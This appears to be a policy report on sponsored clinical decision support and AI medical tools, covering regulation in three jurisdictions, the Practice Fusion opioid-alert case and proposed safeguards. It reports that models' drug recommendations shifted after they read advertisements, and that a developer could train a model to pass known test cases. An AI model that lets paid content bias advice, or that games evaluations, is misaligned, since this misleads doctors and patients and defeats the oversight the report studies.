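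Under an agreement with the FTC, the FDA takes the lead on prescription-drug advertising. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice of this kind. Instead, it typically obtains an order to stop and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. In 2021, the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main method of getting money back for consumers.

### Insurers' use of AI

Several states have limited how insurers use AI to refuse care. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and has barred insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on the basis of medical necessity. California also requires insurers' tools to take into account the patient's own circumstances, not only data about a group. Since September 2025, Texas has barred companies that review treatment requests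 from using an automated system to make all or part of the decision to deny one.

These laws wouldn't settle the dispute over nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing care. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and state insurance laws generally don't reach employers that pay for their workers' care directly. Since 2024, a Medicare rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. Medicare's administrators told insurers that software may predict the length of a stay, but the prediction alone can't justify ending coverage.

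The government has created a similar incentive itself. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, AI companies help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, and Medicare pays them partly from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%. So reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems including late decisions and apparently wrong denials.

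The state laws govern refusals, so they don't stop an insurer or a pharmacy benefit manager from showing doctors a formulary prompt that favours the drug with the biggest rebate.

### The European Union

The EU prohibits advertising prescription medicines to the public, while the US allows it. A chatbot in the EU couldn't lawfully show patients an advertisement for a prescription medicine, even if it was labelled as advertising. Companies in the EU may advertise these medicines to doctors if they include the essential facts from the drug's approved information.

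The EU's medicines directive also defines advertising by its purpose, so it covers any inducement designed to promote a drug's prescription or sale. In 2009 the EU's highest court held that information about a medicine can count as advertising even when a third party publishes it independently of the manufacturer. A paid alert that promoted Brand X would therefore probably count, even if it looked like clinical advice. The directive also bars companies from promoting medicines by giving money or substantial gifts to people who prescribe or supply drugs, but this ban doesn't cover payments to the company that makes their software.

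EU consumer law is stricter than US law on hidden payments for higher search rankings. It bans them outright, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the hidden payment misled anyone. The ban protects consumers but not doctors, and it is less clear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a search result.

Decision support is more likely to need approval as a device in the EU than in the US. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among the functions that can be exempt from device regulation.

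The EU's AI Act adds duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight for AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. These duties don't apply yet; they were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by a year. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A nudge towards one of three equally suitable pills would rarely meet that standard. None of these provisions specifically requires a developer to disclose a drug company's funding.

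### Australia

Prictor concluded in 2022 that Australia had several laws that could punish a scheme like Practice Fusion's but was less likely than the United States to discover one. In Victoria, taking a secret commission carries up to ten years in prison, and other states have similar offences. Federal prosecutors could charge someone who deceived a government body for financial gain with fraud, which carries the same maximum sentence.

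The competition regulator could also sue a vendor for misleading conduct if the vendor had told buyers that its alerts were wholly evidence-based. The medicines regulator could pursue a vendor whose software endangered patients, particularly if someone had been hurt. Neither option works very well against software that favours a sponsor's drug over other suitable drugs, unless the vendor had promised independent advice.

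Australian law protects whistle-blowers from retaliation and exposure, but it doesn't let them sue on the government's behalf or claim a share of what it recovers. Prictor notes that the federal police and civil-liberties groups had called for such suits to be allowed, and that governments had passed up several chances to do so. Medicines Australia, the drug industry's association, published its members' payments to health professionals and patient groups but, as with Open Payments, not payments to software vendors.

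Prictor also criticised Australia's "light-touch" regulation of decision support, which relies on doctors to judge whether each piece of advice suits the patient.

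## Which further rules would have caught the known cases?

An independent review before launch would probably have stopped Practice Fusion's opioid alert. AI companies promise to separate advertisements from advice, but that safeguard would not have stopped the alert, because Purdue paid for the advice itself. Separation is more useful against a model whose choice changes when its input includes an advertisement, provided somebody checks that the separation works.

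The table applies seven proposals to three situations: the Practice Fusion alert, a labelled banner for Brand X beside the prescribing window, and a model that switches between acceptable drugs after reading an advertisement. The banner isn't hidden, so the test in that case is whether each proposal would limit its influence.

| Proposal | Practice Fusion's alert | Labelled banner | Model that reads an advertisement |
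|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Partly, if the rule covered sponsored advice | Already in place | Little effect |
| Public record of payments to vendors | Probably, but months after launch | Adds who paid and how much | Shows the payment, not the shift |
| No promotional text in the model's input | No | No effect | Yes for paid advertisements, no for the open web |
| No advertisements beside advice on the same product | No | Yes | Partly |
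| Independent tests and review | Yes, if specialists read the alert's rules | Little to find | Yes |
| Logs open to regulators | Partly | Shows who saw it | Yes, if somebody looks |
| Ban on drug-maker funding | Yes, if somebody found the payment | Yes | Mostly |

### Labels and payment records

Crossman and colleagues ask how AI tools should label sponsored material and declare conflicts of interest. Shryock reports that the researchers who ran the drug-advertisement experiment want developers to disclose when a model has received an advertisement.

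A rule that covered only advertisements would have missed the Practice Fusion alert, because the contract said the project would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. A rule covering any advice a company had paid for would have put Purdue's name on a prompt about pain, which would presumably have made some doctors warier. But they wouldn't have learned from the label that the alert didn't follow the national opioid guideline, and in the book experiment more than half of people who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book.

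Labels help even less when an advertisement changes the model's own answers. The advertisements in the drug experiment were already labelled as paid content, and most of the models' answers shifted anyway. A notice saying "This model read an advertisement for dapagliflozin" would give a doctor reason to be suspicious, but not the answer the model would have given without the advertisement. If the company can produce that answer, it might as well show it instead.

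Public records of payments would help outsiders more than they would help a doctor in the middle of an appointment. The federal Open Payments database leaves out software vendors, and two bills would extend it to other groups. One, from Senators Charles Grassley and Maggie Hassan, would require manufacturers to report payments to patient advocacy groups, according to Latham & Watkins' *Bipartisan bill aims to expand Sunshine Act reporting for manufacturers*. The other would add payments to telehealth companies and social media influencers, according to the drug safety newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. Congress could add software and AI vendors in the same way.

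Manufacturers report each year's payments by the end of the following March, so Purdue would have had until the end of March 2017 to report anything it paid Practice Fusion in 2016. That deadline fell almost nine months after the alerts began but about two years before they ended. The entry might have looked innocent, since $144,600 of the price was for a "Retrospective Analysis", which sounds like research. To be useful, the rule would have to require manufacturers to name the alert they had funded.

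A reporter or a hospital's software buyer who saw an opioid maker paying a records company nearly $1 million might have asked what the money was for, though few patients would look this up. The same database would have listed the sponsors of Practice Fusion's 13 other arrangements. The public still can't identify those sponsors from the settlement. Manufacturers already report to Open Payments, so the extra cost would probably be small.

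### Separating advertisements from answers

The experimenters also recommend keeping promotional material separate from clinical advice. OpenAI and OpenEvidence say they already do this. A binding rule would make the separation mandatory and remove the cause of the shift that the experiment measured.

The rule shouldn't stop users from showing a model an advertisement themselves. A patient who sees a television commercial for a new pill may reasonably ask a chatbot whether the commercial's claims are true, and the chatbot can't answer without reading them. The rule could bar the company from inserting advertising text but let users paste it in, although that text might still sway the model.

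Chatbots also pick up promotional text through web searches. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. This can happen without anyone buying an advertisement. A developer could restrict medical searches to approved sources, but it would have to choose those sources, and company-funded trials would still appear in good journals. The rule also would not affect any preference for famous brands that the model had learned in training.

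The rule would have removed nothing from the Practice Fusion alert, because Purdue's influence was in the conditions that triggered the alert and the list of treatments it offered. The equivalent safeguard is to separate the people who do clinical work from those who do commercial work. When prosecutors were ready to bring charges, Practice Fusion began reorganising to further separate the two, according to a filing by its parent company, Allscripts (2020). Keeping Purdue's marketers out of the design from the start might have made the alert safer, but Purdue could still have chosen which alert to fund.

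### The medical journals' rule

Medical journals have faced a similar problem for much longer. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) accepts that most journals carry advertising, but its *J. Advertising* says they should not sell advertisements intended to appear beside an article on the same product. It also says that readers should be able to recognise advertisements and that editors should have the final say over which ones appear.

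EBSCO, a rival vendor, argues that some AI tools now break this rule. If the rule had applied to software, and regulators had read "same product" to include the condition a product treats, it would have removed the blood-pressure advertisements from Medical Director's cardiovascular monitor. A narrower reading might have allowed them, because the monitor wasn't about any particular drug.

The rule is harder to apply to AI answers than to journal articles. A journal editor knows what an article says before choosing the advertisement for the facing page. OpenEvidence shows its advertisement while the software is still gathering evidence, so the company may not know whether the answer will mention the advertised drug. It could also argue that an advertisement isn't beside the answer if it disappears before the answer arrives. A workable rule would probably have to cover the question as well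 as the answer, and bar advertisements for a blood pressure drug whenever a doctor asks about high blood pressure.

This rule would be expensive, since advertisers pay to reach doctors who are thinking about the relevant disease. It would also only partly protect a model that read advertisements. The maker of dapagliflozin couldn't buy space next to a question about heart failure, but the rule wouldn't restrict what the software passes to the model.

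Some advertising sellers already accept limits of this kind. Doceree Spark's *Ad Placement Policy* (2025) keeps its promotional messages out of prescribing screens, diagnosis entry, test results and clinical decision support alerts. This is company policy rather than law, and Practice Fusion could have replied that its alert was medical advice, not a promotional message.

### Tests, expert review and logs

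The experimenters want AI developers and health systems to test their tools with and without promotional content. This paired test would catch a model whose answers shifted by a dozen percentage points. The tester would have to repeat it whenever the model, its instructions or its sources changed.

The results should also be broken down by drug. If advertising raised one drug's share by 20 points and lowered another's by 20, the average change would be zero even though the advice to patients had changed.

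An alert with fixed rules needs a different check, in which a specialist compares its conditions with the relevant clinical guideline. A pain specialist could have caught the problem with Practice Fusion's alert by reading its conditions beside the opioid guideline, without testing it on patients. A trial that showed the alert to some doctors and not others, then compared their prescriptions, could easily have missed the effect. Practice Fusion's forecast implied only about one additional opioid patient for every 2,700 who triggered the alerts, so a pilot with 27,000 such patients would expect about ten extra.

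Prosecutors imposed this kind of review on Practice Fusion afterwards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) required an outside organisation to hire medical experts with no financial connection to the sponsor. The experts had to check that each sponsored alert was medically appropriate and "commercially neutral". The neutrality check matters when drugs work equally well, because an alert that always named Brand X would follow the guideline but fail that check.

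Records would help when a review missed something. The closest precedent also comes from the Practice Fusion case, in which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) required the company to keep every version of its code that it used in government-related testing or certification. The equivalent for an AI tool would be to keep the operator's past instructions and the logs, so that a regulator could see whether an advertisement had reached the model.

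A regulator couldn't have learned the purpose of the Practice Fusion alert from logs alone, because the evidence was in emails. To limit the risk to patients' privacy, a regulator could keep a random sample of the logs with names removed. OpenEvidence receives about a million questions a day, so even a 1% sample would contain roughly 100,000 questions asked during a sponsor's ten-day campaign. A detailed medical history can identify a patient even without a name, so the regulator would still have to restrict who could read the sample.

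### A ban on drug-maker money

Public Citizen, a consumer group, has petitioned the FDA to ban advertising of prescription drugs to the public. It argues that the FDA can't keep up. The agency doesn't approve most advertisements in advance, so a misleading one may run for months before the manufacturer gets a warning. From 2017 to 2023, its drug-promotion office sent 40 warning letters, seven of them about sponsored social media posts. Public Citizen expects AI-guided advertising, which uses people's preferences and purchases, to make monitoring even harder.

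Such a ban would keep prescription-drug advertisements out of patients' chatbots, but it wouldn't cover advertisements to doctors or payments to the companies that make doctors' software. EBSCO asks doctors to boycott decision support tools that carry drug advertisements. To cover all three situations in the table, lawmakers would have to bar drug makers from funding these tools at all.

The Practice Fusion deal was already illegal, and another prohibition wouldn't have revealed it. But a complete ban would have made the case much easier to prove, because the contract itself would have been enough. Prosecutors instead had to show that the payment was meant to increase prescriptions.

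A ban would remove the Brand X banner and stop anyone from selling drug advertisements that a model might read. It wouldn't remove promotional web pages or affect insurers or pharmacy benefit managers, whose prompts can also favour the option that pays them best.

### What sponsorship pays for

The best argument for sponsored tools is that they reach doctors who might otherwise have nothing comparable. OpenEvidence says advertising lets it offer the same service to large institutions and small practices. A rural doctor who works alone has no hospital library, and may help patients more with a good ad-supported tool than with none.

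OpenEvidence was earning a little over $100 million a year in early 2026 and counted about 650,000 American doctors as users, so replacing its advertising revenue would take roughly $154 per doctor per year. If half of them refused to pay, the rest would each have to pay about $308. Many practices could afford that, and a government could subsidise those that couldn't.

But investors expect far more. Michael Robinson of Craft Ventures told MedCity News (2026) that American drug makers spend roughly $20–25 billion a year on digital advertising and more questions from doctors mean more advertising space to sell. A ban would end that prospect and perhaps some of the investment that has improved the tool. It would also remove a reason to show doctors more advertisements each year.

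A complete ban on sponsored alerts would have stopped Purdue's, but it would also have stopped useful ones. In docnotes' *when sponsored cds is a crime* (2020), a former employee of a medical software company recalls a statin maker that wanted to fund alerts about patients who might benefit from a statin but had not been offered one. Untreated high cholesterol is a real problem, and the software company was under pressure to find revenue. Merck's vaccine reminders and AstraZeneca's heart failure alert are other examples of useful sponsored alerts.

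One compromise would let manufacturers pay into a common fund while independent clinicians choose and write the alerts. The fund could also pay for alerts about cheap generics, which have no wealthy sponsor. But a statin maker may not contribute if the money could go to a reminder about kidney tests. Companies that contribute only when they can choose the alert are paying for that choice, which the rule is meant to prevent.

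Advertisements can also tell doctors about new drugs and prompt patients to mention symptoms they had not raised before. Public Citizen's petition describes a 2005 experiment in which actors visited doctors with symptoms of either major depression or adjustment disorder, a reaction to stress that usually passes. Those who asked for medication, whether by brand name or as "something that might help", were more likely to get an antidepressant. Public Citizen counts this as harm. A prescription may have been good care for the actors presenting major depression, but it is harder to defend for those presenting adjustment disorder. Since requests that named no brand also raised prescribing, patients could get much of the benefit from health campaigns that no manufacturer funded.

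Strict rules have other drawbacks. Every review delays good alerts as well as bad ones, and a large vendor can afford it more easily than a new one. It therefore makes sense to require expert review only for advice that a company has paid for, and to exempt ordinary reminders written by a hospital's own staff.

### Who would run the tests, and who would pay

Practice Fusion had to pay for its own oversight, but it couldn't choose the reviewer alone. It proposed two candidates, and prosecutors could accept its preference, pick the other or ask for more names. People who had worked for the company or held an interest in it were ineligible. Practice Fusion also had to promise not to employ the reviewer for two years afterwards.

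The arrangement still broke down when the reviewer resigned. Prosecutors' complaints included unpaid expenses and poor access. Practice Fusion settled them for $200,000, without admitting a breach, under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement & Release Agreement* (2022). The original terms allowed penalties of $15,000 a day, so the payment equaled about 13 days of penalties. The reviewer's reports went to the company and the prosecutors under a confidentiality agreement, so the doctors who used the software had no right to see them.

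A regulator could avoid some of these problems by collecting a fee from every vendor, assigning the testers itself and publishing the results. The existing certification bodies could do the testing. But the government alleged that Practice Fusion had deceived one of them, so they would need access to the working product and not just the vendor's demonstration.

The cost seems manageable. Detecting a two-point shift might take 1,225 cases. If doctors charged $300 to write and check each one, the set would cost about $370,000, or less than 0.4% of OpenEvidence's annual revenue. Testers could use the same cases for several vendors, but they would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly, since a developer that had seen the cases could train its model to pass.

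Hospitals can demand test results, funding details and access to logs before they connect an AI tool to patients' records, without waiting for a regulator. People who use a free chatbot at home have nobody to negotiate for them, so a regulator or a publicly funded research team would have to test those tools.
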